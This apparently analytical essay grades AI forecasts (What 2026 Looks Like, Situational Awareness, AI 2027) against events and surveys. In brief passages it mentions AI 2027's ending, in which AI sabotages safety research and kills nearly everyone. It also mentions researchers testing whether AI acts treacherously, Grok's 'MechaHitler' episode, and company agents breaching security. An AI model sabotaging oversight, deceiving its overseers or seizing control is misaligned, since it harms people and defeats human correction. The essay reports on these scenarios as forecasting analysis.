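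| 2024 | AI propaganda spreads widely | Much less visible effect than he feared | Miss |
| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts | Happened in late 2022, with a catch | Partial |
| 2025 | Developers make models run longer instead of making them bigger | Reasoning models and agents | Hit |
| 2025 | Safety researchers set traps to see whether AI will do something treacherous, with confusing results | Common in 2025 | Hit |
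| 2026 | AI assistants do serious economic work | Agents in real use, mostly in programming | Hit |
| 2026 | Assistants also play video games with their users | No such product took off | Miss |
| 2026 | The internet splits into four political territories with separate technology | People moved between platforms, but no such split | Miss |
| 2026 | AI doesn't speed up world economic growth | No visible acceleration, though full-year figures are not out | Probable hit |

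*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* rates 19 of 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 as fully right, nine as ambiguous or partly right, and seven as wrong. (Its summary row misprints the last two numbers as eight and six.) The fully correct share fell from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. This may be because the later predictions looked further ahead, but the mix of topics also changed, with a long passage on propaganda in the 2024 chapter. The grader spent about an hour grading, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was about to publish AI 2027 with Kokotajlo. A grader with no connection to Kokotajlo might have been harsher.

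The retrospectives disagree most clearly about the size of models in 2024. The 2025 grader listed "we don't see anything substantially bigger" among the three most impressive predictions, while Collier counted it as wrong because companies trained some bigger models. Kokotajlo's figure of 5 × 10^25 operations is easier to judge than the word "substantially". It was close to the roughly 3 × 10^25 for Grok-2, which a commenter on the 2025 post suggested as a fair example of a large 2024 run.

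The grade for chip controls also depends on wording. Astral Codex Ten's verdict on Kokotajlo was "He got it all right", followed immediately by exceptions, including that the controls came in late 2022, not 2024. But Kokotajlo wrote only that the two countries were "in a full-on chip battle now", which was true in 2024 regardless of when the battle began.

Kokotajlo's prediction about propaganda is harder to grade. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this", then added that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. If so, nobody can grade the size of the effect, but the visible consequences can still be checked. He had imagined Mormons building a "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email, social network and payment system, and nothing of the kind exists.

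Kokotajlo was right about agents, but partly for the wrong reason. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, developers train language models to play Diplomacy, a game of negotiation and betrayal, and the same technique then produces useful assistants. A Diplomacy program called Cicero arrived three years earlier than the story predicted, but by Kokotajlo's recollection it matched people only when they didn't know they were playing against an AI. Useful agents came instead from training on programming, mathematics and web research. General models remained weak at games. Claude Opus 4.7 needed about 112,000 steps to finish Pokémon Red in May 2026, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Kokotajlo now thinks he should have worked out the cost, since processing video is expensive and few people would pay more for a chatbot that plays Minecraft.

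He also underestimated how much algorithms would improve, though he assumed faster progress than Cotra had. In *What 2026 looks like*, training a giant model takes a tenth as much computation in 2025 as in 2020. Researchers later estimated that the computation needed halves every eight months, so the reduction over those five years would be about 180-fold. The slow end of their range gives about 20-fold. This fits the 2025 grader's impression that Kokotajlo had been too cautious about capabilities.

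### Counting orders of magnitude

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) made fewer claims about daily life than *What 2026 Looks Like* and showed more of its calculations. Aschenbrenner expected AI to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026. He called it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027, and he expected superintelligence by the end of the decade.

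In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he got the 2027 date by counting orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Training compute had grown by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, and better algorithms had reduced the compute needed for a given result at about the same rate. Adding the two gives growth in effective compute. His third category, "unhobbling", covers changes that let a model use abilities it already has. The table gives his estimates in orders of magnitude.

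| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | Forecast for 2023–2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute, total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling | From raw model to chatbot | From chatbot to "drop-in remote worker" |

Aschenbrenner's best guess was that compute and algorithms would together contribute five orders of magnitude over four years, a 100,000-fold increase. That is ten times what his trends imply, although he wrote that his forecast required only "believing in straight lines on a graph". Each trend adds half an order of magnitude a year, so together they give four orders of magnitude over four years, a 10,000-fold increase. Reaching five requires either compute growth at the top of his range or algorithmic progress faster than its trend.

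The step from effective compute to ability is less precise. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 roughly to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and reasoned that another jump of the same size should produce something like an expert. He admitted that the comparison was flawed. The compute count doesn't show how many orders of magnitude separate a high-school student from an AI researcher. Two months later, Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the case for AGI by 2027 depended on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

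Unhobbling was the most original part of Situational Awareness. Aschenbrenner cited METR results in which the same GPT-4 model went from 5% on a set of agent tasks to 20% with the training it had at release, and to nearly 40% with later training and better tools. He expected three more changes: models would learn the background of a job as a new employee does, operate a computer like a person, and think for much longer. GPT-4 could usefully think for only a few hundred tokens. He equated that to a few minutes of human thought, a hundred thousand tokens to a work week, and millions to several months. He guessed that a little reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and correct their mistakes over such lengths. Companies have since produced reasoning models and agents in much this way, though they needed a great deal of reinforcement learning.

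He also gave a reason for concentrating so much probability on a few years. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, but the industry was adding orders of magnitude of it far faster than would be possible after the early 2030s, when the size of the economy would limit spending. AGI would therefore come soon or perhaps a long time later. Epoch AI describes a related limit that may come sooner. The leading laboratories probably still use less than half of the world's AI compute, so they can increase their compute by taking a larger share. That may stop working within a few years, and their growth would then depend on how fast the world makes chips.

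### How Aschenbrenner's claims fared

The website's version of the sentence about graduates says "many college graduates", while the PDF edition of 6 June 2024 makes a stronger claim by saying only "college graduates". The prediction came true on exams, and AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* judged the website's version absolutely true of both homework and exams. Nobody has shown that it holds for jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed about two-thirds of four-to-eight-hour research tasks, though many new graduates would fail them too. The larger difference is that a graduate learns the job over several months, and Aschenbrenner himself had listed long-term memory among the things models lacked.

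The compute forecast in Situational Awareness did very well. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, or just over half an order of magnitude, which almost exactly matches the forecast. Situational Awareness predicted a cluster equivalent to about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2026. Starting from the 100,000 at xAI's Colossus 1 in September 2024, the measured trend reaches a million in August 2026. This check covers only the size of data centers, because companies don't publish how much compute and how many algorithmic improvements go into their closed models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether effective compute is on course to grow by four orders of magnitude or five.

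Aschenbrenner expected many trillions of dollars of investment before the end of the decade, and Epoch AI says AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion. He also argued that developers would need American natural gas despite their climate pledges. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, notes that Meta later ordered ten gas plants for a planned data center in Louisiana, and that grid demand from data centers grew 22% in 2025. Because data centers use only a small share of American electricity, that increase is still far from the "tens of percent" growth in total American electricity production that he expected by 2030.

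Reviewers disagree about which of Aschenbrenner's predictions was furthest off. Jamie Harris, in *How did Leopold do* (2026), chose revenue. Aschenbrenner had predicted that it would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the best figure in March was $60 billion. A commenter replied that being off by less than a factor of two, with three months to go, wasn't so bad. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a post that by its author's account was probably over 30% AI-written, counted three major predictions on track, two open, two too early to grade and one clearly wrong, which was that open-source models would fade.

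The open-source miss looks more serious than the revenue miss because he was wrong about the direction. Revenue that is 40% short of a forecast can catch up within months when sales are growing several-fold a year. He expected outsiders to fall behind because laboratories had stopped publishing their methods, but within a year the open model DeepSeek-R1 had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests. This also weakens his political argument for locking down laboratories to keep their secrets from China, since secrecy gains less time if Chinese companies can find similar methods themselves and publish the resulting models.

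Situational Awareness predicts AI that can do an AI researcher's work by the end of 2027 and some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, so these later stages are still unresolved. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic still needed human researchers. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to come from automated researchers making a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, at least ten times the normal rate. METR's estimate for Anthropic, which covers overall progress and not just algorithms, was about twice the normal rate.

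Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in how people read this record. Fortune (2026) reports that he turned the essay into the investment thesis of a hedge fund with more than $1.5 billion under management. The fund gains if investors come to share his view of AI, though he also risks large losses if he is wrong.

### Which kinds of claim held up

Both scenarios were most accurate on technology and spending, which follow measurable trends. Companies order chips and power years ahead, so in 2024 Aschenbrenner could base part of his forecast for 2026 on existing plans. Kokotajlo had no such plans in 2021. He took his spending estimates from Cotra's projections and worked out the order of the technical steps by asking what developers would obviously try next with a model that predicts text. He told Collier that he had been somewhat lucky to get the exact years.

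Collier suggested that AI optimists underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo's prediction about chip factories is a good example. By the 2025 grader's count, seven opened between 2022 and 2024, and none could make the most advanced chips. Kokotajlo called the general rule a myth, noting that he had also predicted no self-driving cars soon and had underestimated how many people would use chatbots. The data centers Aschenbrenner predicted support Kokotajlo's view, since they are physical projects that arrived on time. The rule may still hold for chip factories, which take longer to build and need equipment that few companies can make.

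The forecasts about society and politics were the least accurate. Kokotajlo expected technology companies to keep leaning left and moderating more each year, as they were in 2021, but Elon Musk bought Twitter and some of the companies switched sides. Kokotajlo also referred to "Harris' election" in 2024, which Donald Trump won. Political trends are harder to extrapolate than trends in compute, because a few people's decisions can reverse them within months, while compute growth depends on thousands of engineers and years of investment. Some of Aschenbrenner's political statements weren't forecasts. He asked whether anyone would "do the Manhattan Project in the UAE" as a warning against building there. Dubach reports that a data center planned to reach 5 gigawatts was under construction there, so others rejected his advice, but that doesn't make it a failed prediction.

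### Whether a good start supports the rest

Kokotajlo's published story stops just before the part people disagree about most. In a later comment on *What 2026 looks like*, he said that AI takes over in his unfinished 2027 draft, and that the story would have reached runaway technological change between 2027 and 2029. He wanted this on record because readers who thought AGI was more than 20 years away had found the 2026 story reasonable without noticing where it led. He challenged them to name an ability that AI would need to speed up AI research but that his 2026 systems lacked even in weak form.

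The apparent acceleration at Anthropic partly supports this challenge. One answer is that research taste at OpenAI still came mostly from people. Another is that the published years of What 2026 Looks Like barely test the feedback loop. Its closest prediction was that AI would help design chips in 2024, with a small but growing effect. Its successes are therefore better evidence about the sequence from chatbots to agents than about how agents affect research.

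People who trusted the trend in 2021 were still right about something that many careful people missed. In August of that year, the month Kokotajlo published, professional forecasters predicted how well AI would do by June 2022 on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Aschenbrenner notes that the best model far exceeded even the upper end of their range. But the trend's continuation gives little reason to favor someone who expects AGI in 2027 over someone who expects the same growth in compute but thinks AGI needs far more of it.

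Asked how much his record should raise confidence in AI 2027, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He thought AI 2027 should be harder to get right than the 2021 essay because, although it covers fewer years, it includes more technical transitions, including one in which AI takes over the research.

The 2021 story was unlikely to come true as a whole, like any long chain of steps. If each year had a 60% chance of going roughly as written, given that the earlier years had, all five would do so only about 8% of the time. But individual claims can be right even when the story around them is wrong. Assistants arrived in about the right year without the Diplomacy training that was supposed to produce them, so a reader could have planned for the assistants and ignored the prediction about Diplomacy.

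Writing a scenario can also raise new questions. Kokotajlo says he first wondered what chatbots would learn to say about their own feelings when he got to the part of his story where millions of people were asking them. He expected companies to start with flat denials and drop them later, and he thinks he was partly right. A list of yes-or-no questions would probably have left this topic out, because nobody was asking about it in 2021.

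A single scenario can't provide a baseline for comparison. Kokotajlo challenged anyone who mocked his errors to produce a scenario from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. This is a fair reply to critics who have the benefit of hindsight, but it doesn't measure his skill, because few people wrote anything comparable that year and his essay is famous partly because so much of it came true.

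## AI 2027 against events

Kokotajlo's 2021 story contained few numbers, but his next scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), has many, with dates for benchmark scores, company revenue, computing power and the speed of AI research. The team called it their best guess about the future and said they aimed for predictive accuracy. They also planned to award thousands of dollars for the best alternative scenarios, which could supply some of the rival forecasts that were missing in 2021.

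The AI Futures Project graded the scenario in February and August 2026, and both times found events moving more slowly than in the scenario. In November it concluded that AI was speeding up AI research earlier than in the scenario.

### The story and its dates

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The table lists the main stages, most of which Lifland described in his AXRP interview, alongside what had happened by the end of November 2026.

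| Date in the story | Stage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Agents that use a computer appear but are unreliable, and coding agents begin to change programming | Happened about on time |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain trains a model that is great at helping AI research, with rivals three to nine months behind | AI helped mostly with coding, and the leading companies were closer together |
| Early 2026 | AI makes progress in AI software 1.5 times as fast | Coding agents took off, but estimates of the speed-up vary widely |
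| Mid-2026 | China merges its AI projects and gives priority to getting chips | No sign of it |
| Early 2027 | AI comes close to automating all coding, and China steals OpenBrain's model | Not due |
| Mid-2027 | AI passes human level | Not due |
| Early 2028 | Superintelligence | Not due |
| 2028 to 2030 | Robots build more robots, and AI comes to run almost everything | Not due |

AI 2027 has two endings. In one, OpenBrain sees signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research but keeps racing, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and ends up with AI that probably shares human goals. Lifland said the authors tried to write a good ending that allowed a longer slowdown, but couldn't make the politics believable.

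The year in the title was the one Kokotajlo thought most likely for AGI. It was also his median when the group began writing, but by publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The authors kept the original dates because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. Scott Alexander, a third author, writes in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten that he puts the chance of AGI at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

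A story built from the most likely next step each time can also predict events too early. Commenters on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside grading of AI 2027, pointed out that a step can finish only slightly early but can finish very late. If a story has ten consecutive steps, each with a 75% chance of taking one month and a 25% chance of taking five, using the most likely length for each step gives a total of ten months, but the average total is 20. Lifland replied that "mode" referred only to the most likely year for the main milestone, and that the authors had considered both how likely each step was and whether the whole story was plausible.

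### The pace multiplier

The pace multiplier expresses how fast events are moving compared with the story:

`pace = time the story takes to reach a level ÷ time reality takes`

In AI 2027, the leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after publication. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months, so progress on this measure was between a third and half of the forecast pace.

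The takeoff in AI 2027 runs from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by a pace of 0.65 gives a takeoff from about December 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo got mid-2028 to mid-2030 when they used their newer model to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians implied from the start that progress would be slower than the scenario's pace of 1. AI 2027 has AI passing human level 27 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median of 2028, taken as the middle of that year, was 39 months away, which implies a pace of about 0.7. Lifland's median of 2031 implies about 0.36. A measured pace of 0.65 was therefore close to what Kokotajlo expected and much faster than Lifland expected, so it counts against the scenario's dates but not against either man's median.

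### Grading the predictions for 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded 15 numerical predictions and concluded that progress was at about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027. The table shows the main results. For SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the SWE-bench programming test, the pace is the share of the predicted gain that models achieved. The paces for valuation and research speed-up come from a later exchange on the blog Second Thoughts.

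| Measure | In AI 2027 | Outcome | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | About 0.2 |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly above 1 |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached in October 2025 | 0.44 |
| 80% time horizon for coding | A rising curve | Depends on which curve counts | 1.04 or 0.66 |
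| Speed-up of AI software research | A rising curve | Near the level the authors first gave for April 2025 | 0.17 |
| Computing power | Fast growth | Mostly as predicted, except perhaps for the largest training run | Near 1 |

A 2025 forecasting survey provides a partial baseline for judging AI 2027. Its respondents were also too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, expecting a top score of 88% by the end of the year when the actual best was 81%. The AI 2027 team beat other forecasters most clearly on revenue. Survey respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, while the scenario's figure for OpenAI was only 10% too low.

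The time-horizon grade has two values because a graph that the authors shared in April 2025 contained an error. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace of that graph's curve, but 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the simulations that put the superhuman coder in March 2027. The corrected curve is a better guide to what the model implied, but the authors chose it after the fact, and the faulty graph is what the public saw. If five categories counted equally, switching between the two curves would change the overall grade by nearly eight percentage points.

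The weights matter even more. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within each category and then across categories. This gave 58% to 66%, depending on the type of average. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. At 84% the takeoff starts in May 2027, and at 58% it starts in April 2028. Their choice was reasonable because computing power is easier to predict than what AI can do with it. It also made the scenario look less accurate, so they did not pick the weights that favored them.

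They graded their written predictions more favorably, judging most to be on pace, but acknowledged that some were easy. For example, a long passage about how companies train AI to follow written principles was already true when they published it. They had also predicted that AI would no longer misbehave unprompted as badly as in 2023 and 2024. They were unsure how to count the episode in which xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", because users had provoked some of its behavior but perhaps not all.

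*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from October 2025, had been more generous. It concluded that predictions for August had come true in September, late by "weeks, not months". The scenario predicted a score of 65% on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% at the end of September, and another system reached 70% a few days later. The assessment credited Sonnet 4.5 with 82% on SWE-bench Verified, a score that relied on running many attempts in parallel and choosing the best.

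Several readers disputed this. August was about four months after publication, so a one-month delay already meant that progress was taking 25% longer. If that continued, the events predicted for January 2027 would happen around June. One reader objected that the parallel attempts might not count. Even if they did, scores had risen 12 points in six months, or two points a month, but the prediction required three. The OSWorld scores also came from a revised version of the test, on which one older model scored eight points higher and another seven points lower. The readers had the better argument about speed, and Lifland and Kokotajlo's own grade four months later was harsher than the outsider's.

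### Why the uplift grade was so low

Second Thoughts argued that the overall figure of 65% hid the most important failure. In the scenario, everything after 2026 depends on AI speeding up AI research, and on that measure the pace was only 17%. Most of the other measures, such as benchmark scores and data centers, had little to do with what AI could accomplish in the real world.

Kokotajlo and Lifland both replied that the 17% was misleading, because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when they published the scenario. To use made-up numbers, suppose they originally thought uplift was 1.2x at the start and predicted 1.5x by now, but they currently believe it rose from 1.05x to 1.25x. Measured from the original 1.2x, uplift has gained only 0.05 of the predicted 0.3, a pace of 17%, but measured from the revised 1.05x, it has gained 0.2, a pace of 67%.

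Neither percentage is a good measure of the delay. If uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, going from 1.25x to 1.5x takes one doubling, so in this example progress is five months behind the forecast. The writer corrected the post after the replies. The original criticism was still partly valid, because nobody can observe this speed-up directly. Lifland called the group's figure an educated guess, and it turned out to be wrong even for the month in which they published.

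Kokotajlo also pointed out that the leading companies' revenue had passed the scenario's figures by the spring of 2026, and he considered revenue closely related to real-world ability. Lifland thought valuations had also caught up with the $1 trillion that AI 2027 gives for April 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were each trading slightly above that on secondary markets, where investors resell existing shares. The grade again depended on the source, since another commenter preferred official valuations and gave OpenAI's as $852 billion.

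### The August regrading

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90% of the story's pace. That range puts the start of the takeoff between March and October 2027. Using 75%, the group calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027:

`2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25)/0.75 = 2027.58`

This calculation assumes that the story's Automated Coder arrives at the start of 2027. Using March 2027, when the story's slightly stronger superhuman coder arrives, gives late October 2027.

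The group had also changed what it measured. It dropped the predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025, skipped the one about DeepCent's computing budget for lack of data, and graded research speed-up separately for public and internal models. The dropped predictions included one of the worst results, SWE-bench Verified, and some of the better ones, on computing power. Part of the increase from 65% may therefore come from the different list of measures. Old predictions are less useful for judging the current pace, but they still belong in the forecasters' record.

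The group kept its largest error in the results. It had predicted that AI would become much more important to the public, but the survey it had chosen to measure this showed no progress. AI did seem more prominent to the group, so it wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure. It may be right, but a better measure can only improve its next forecast.

AI 2027's section on mid-2026, titled "China Wakes Up", was mostly wrong. Its authors saw no sign that the Communist Party had merged the country's AI projects or made a large push for chips. The prediction that China would trail by six months was close to the gap of about seven months found by an analysis based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. AI 2027 also expected the leading company to be able to keep out organized criminals and disloyal employees. In August, its authors doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI had reached that standard,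 because the companies' own AI agents could still break through their security.

### The November reversal

Lifland and colleagues published their next update on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. They inferred from METR's figures that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate, a level the story reaches five months later. The measure that had been furthest behind the story in February was now ahead of it, mainly because the group had replaced its own estimate with METR's.

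An overall pace of 1.7x can be ahead of the story because the story's figures cover only software progress. As a rough calculation, if software research and added computing power each account for half of normal progress, an overall pace of 1.7x means that software research is going 2.4 times as fast as normal. The story has 1.5x in early 2026 and 1.9x at the end of the year, so it would reach 2.4x some way into 2027.

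This result is uncertain, because METR said it would not be surprised by a total acceleration of only 1.3x. If AI caused 80% of that, the overall pace due to AI would be 1.24x, and software research would be just under 1.5 times as fast. The story reaches that level in early 2026, so events would be most of a year behind it. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning for the 80%, so outsiders have little chance of narrowing the range.

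Being five months ahead on this measure also doesn't mean the rest of the scenario has arrived early. By April 2027, five months after November 2026, the scenario's AI has already automated coding. But in late 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks that take a person half a day or more. Either AI assistants can speed up research much more than AI 2027 assumes, or the estimate of 1.7x is too high.

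Time horizons, by contrast, appear to be behind the scenario. At the scenario's pace, the group's original model implied an 80% horizon of about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In METR's November tests, the best models had a horizon of about one work week. If that is a 50% horizon, METR's formula gives an 80% horizon of 2.5 to 10 hours. Reaching 120 hours would then take 3.6 to 5.6 doublings, or 13 to 20 months at the current rate of one every 3.6 months. The comparison is rough because the task suite is new, but it is consistent with Naam's view that the scenario overestimates the length of real research tasks AI can do.

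### New forecasts from a surprised model

In November, the group tried several ways of forecasting the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
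| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | 2027, if better software alone can sustain the acceleration |
| Use the August model, keeping only simulations that match 1.7x | February 2027 |

Most of these dates fall within a year of each other, but the methods share a lot of evidence. They rely heavily on Anthropic, and the straight-line method is a simplified version of the August model. Staff reports, which METR considers very weak evidence, give the latest date. The group noted that self-reports may exaggerate uplift, but that assuming steady exponential growth may be too cautious.

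The last method, keeping only the matching simulations, is a standard way to use new evidence when the model is roughly right. But even with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4% of the August model's simulations had reached 1.7x by November. A result this unlikely is also a reason to doubt the model, and the remaining simulations still contain any structural error it has. The group looked for the cause of the failure but could not reach a strong conclusion.

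In the typical remaining simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the accounts of OpenAI's staff, who still credited people with most of their central ideas. It fits better with preliminary results from P-Zero Research, mentioned in the August update, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Also requiring that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2x in May made the forecast slower. Under that condition, the extra progress grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months, whereas it grew even faster in most of the simulations that matched only the November figure.

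The November update unanimously forecasts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The update was published quickly and warns that its modeling might contain errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions.

Their forecast assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. The same update calls for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If the companies took this advice, a missed date in 2027 would not count against the forecast. The group has not said what would count as a substantial slowdown, so cases like Anthropic's new 14-day wait before using each frontier model in research could be disputed later.

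### How the authors' dates moved

The AI Futures Project has published a record of its members' median forecasts. In the table, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 figures for AGI are approximate because the project said only that they had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo: AGI | Lifland: AGI | Kokotajlo: Automated Coder | Lifland: Automated Coder |
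|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In July 2025, Lifland moved his date later because of corrections to the group's model and METR's finding that AI had slowed experienced developers. He moved it later again in November after seeing early results from the new model, which the AI Futures Project released in December. Kokotajlo said events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. From April 2026, both men moved their dates earlier as coding agents improved.

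By August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. In November, both expected one in 2027. This was a very large change for Lifland, who in his published August range had given the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, only a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027. If his August probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 was 15%, moving to 50% would require evidence nearly six times as likely if one arrives by then as if one doesn't. METR's report may be that strong if its central estimate is right, but it is much weaker evidence if the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range.

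A forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because any foreseeable change should already be in the forecast. Both men mostly moved their forecasts later between April 2025 and January 2026, then moved them earlier at every revision from April 2026 on. These long runs in one direction suggest that they adjusted too slowly, but there are too few revisions to show it.

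Kokotajlo and Lifland made much larger changes to their forecasts before AI 2027 was published than they have since. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, based on odds he gave at the time, and had fallen to 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2032 by December 2024. The changes since publication attract more attention because a difference of two years now affects what people do next.

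### The critics

Newspapers paid most attention to the forecast dates when those dates moved later. In January 2026, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* repeated the Guardian's account for Romanian readers and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian and other papers had attributed a result to Kokotajlo that the project's website had calculated from Lifland's inputs.

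The same article recalled that Gary Marcus had called AI 2027 a work of fiction. His description fits the parts about secret deals and stolen models better than the revenue figures, which were nearly right. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, objected more specifically that AI would need many more practical skills to handle the messiness of the real world, and that the world's inertia would delay any complete change in society. The scenario's wrong prediction about China fits his view. But inertia outside AI companies would not necessarily slow research inside them, where the scenario's takeoff happens.

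Zvi Mowshowitz thought the group should have made much of the November update's change months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing faster progress inside their companies. He nevertheless put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the group did, and worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress, so waiting for METR's results was more defensible than he allowed.

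A commenter on Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027 combines two stories, one of ordinary progress until early 2027 and one of a sudden leap afterward. The accuracy of the first would not show that the second is right. A skeptical reader of *Checking in on AI-2027* similarly said he found most of the earlier story unsurprising and began to expect something different only at the start of 2027, when the scenario's AI can carry on AI research without people.

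Lifland replied to a similar argument in Second Thoughts that useful evidence would appear before AI matched people at everything, though it would need careful interpretation. METR's estimate that AI sped up overall progress by 1.7x in 2026 is evidence of this kind, because the ordinary account that most skeptics accepted did not include such a speedup. The filtered August model's median date of February 2027 will provide a more direct test within months.

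## Surveys and forecasting tournaments

In surveys and forecasting tournaments, everyone answers the same questions, and the organizers record all the answers. Most of the questions resolved so far were about outcomes one to three years ahead, such as benchmark scores and revenue. Many of the same people have also given dates for human-level AI, which nobody can grade yet.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

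Aschenbrenner's example of forecasters underestimating AI on the MATH test came from a contest organized by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose group had created the test. In August 2021, Steinhardt recruited professional forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate probabilities (Steinhardt 2022, *AI forecasting one year in*). They predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be at the end of June in each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark.

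For June 2022, the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, up from 6.9%, and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both far in the upper tails of their forecasts. They came closer on the other two benchmarks, somewhat underestimating progress on understanding video and somewhat overestimating progress on recognizing images altered to fool a model.

The MATH error looked much worse because Google published its 50.3% result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts resolved. The previous best was about 7%, so the 12.7% forecast would have been slightly too high if the deadline had been a day earlier. The forecasters had expected scores to pass 50% by June 2025, three years later than they did.

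A reader of Steinhardt's post suggested checking how fast scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, for example, scores had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That history would have been a good reason to assign a higher probability to large jumps on MATH.

Hypermind's software also limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought the limit might explain his miss on MMLU, but said the MATH result would very likely have surprised him anyway. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. That forecast gave only about a one-in-four chance of a MATH score above 50% even in 2026.

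Steinhardt made his own forecasts the following year. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he compares the best scores in June 2023 with his median for each benchmark. The MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below his median, and the MMLU score was somewhat above his median. He ranked himself about equal with Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and ahead of the AI experts and superforecasters in a separate tournament, with Hypermind last. At one point Hypermind's median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing models would give 74.2%.

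This ranking covers only two benchmarks, and Steinhardt was judging himself. The tournament participants had also forecast 2024 instead of 2023, so he had to compare their answers with Metaculus's newer forecasts. But he had published his reasoning in advance, so he could check that as well as the final numbers. He had correctly expected larger models to drive progress on MMLU, but had forgotten that companies would also train them on more data.

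One participant in both contests declined to forecast MMLU because he had known GPT-4's score months before the public. If others in his position had answered, they would have improved the forecast without showing that anyone could predict AI progress from public evidence.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

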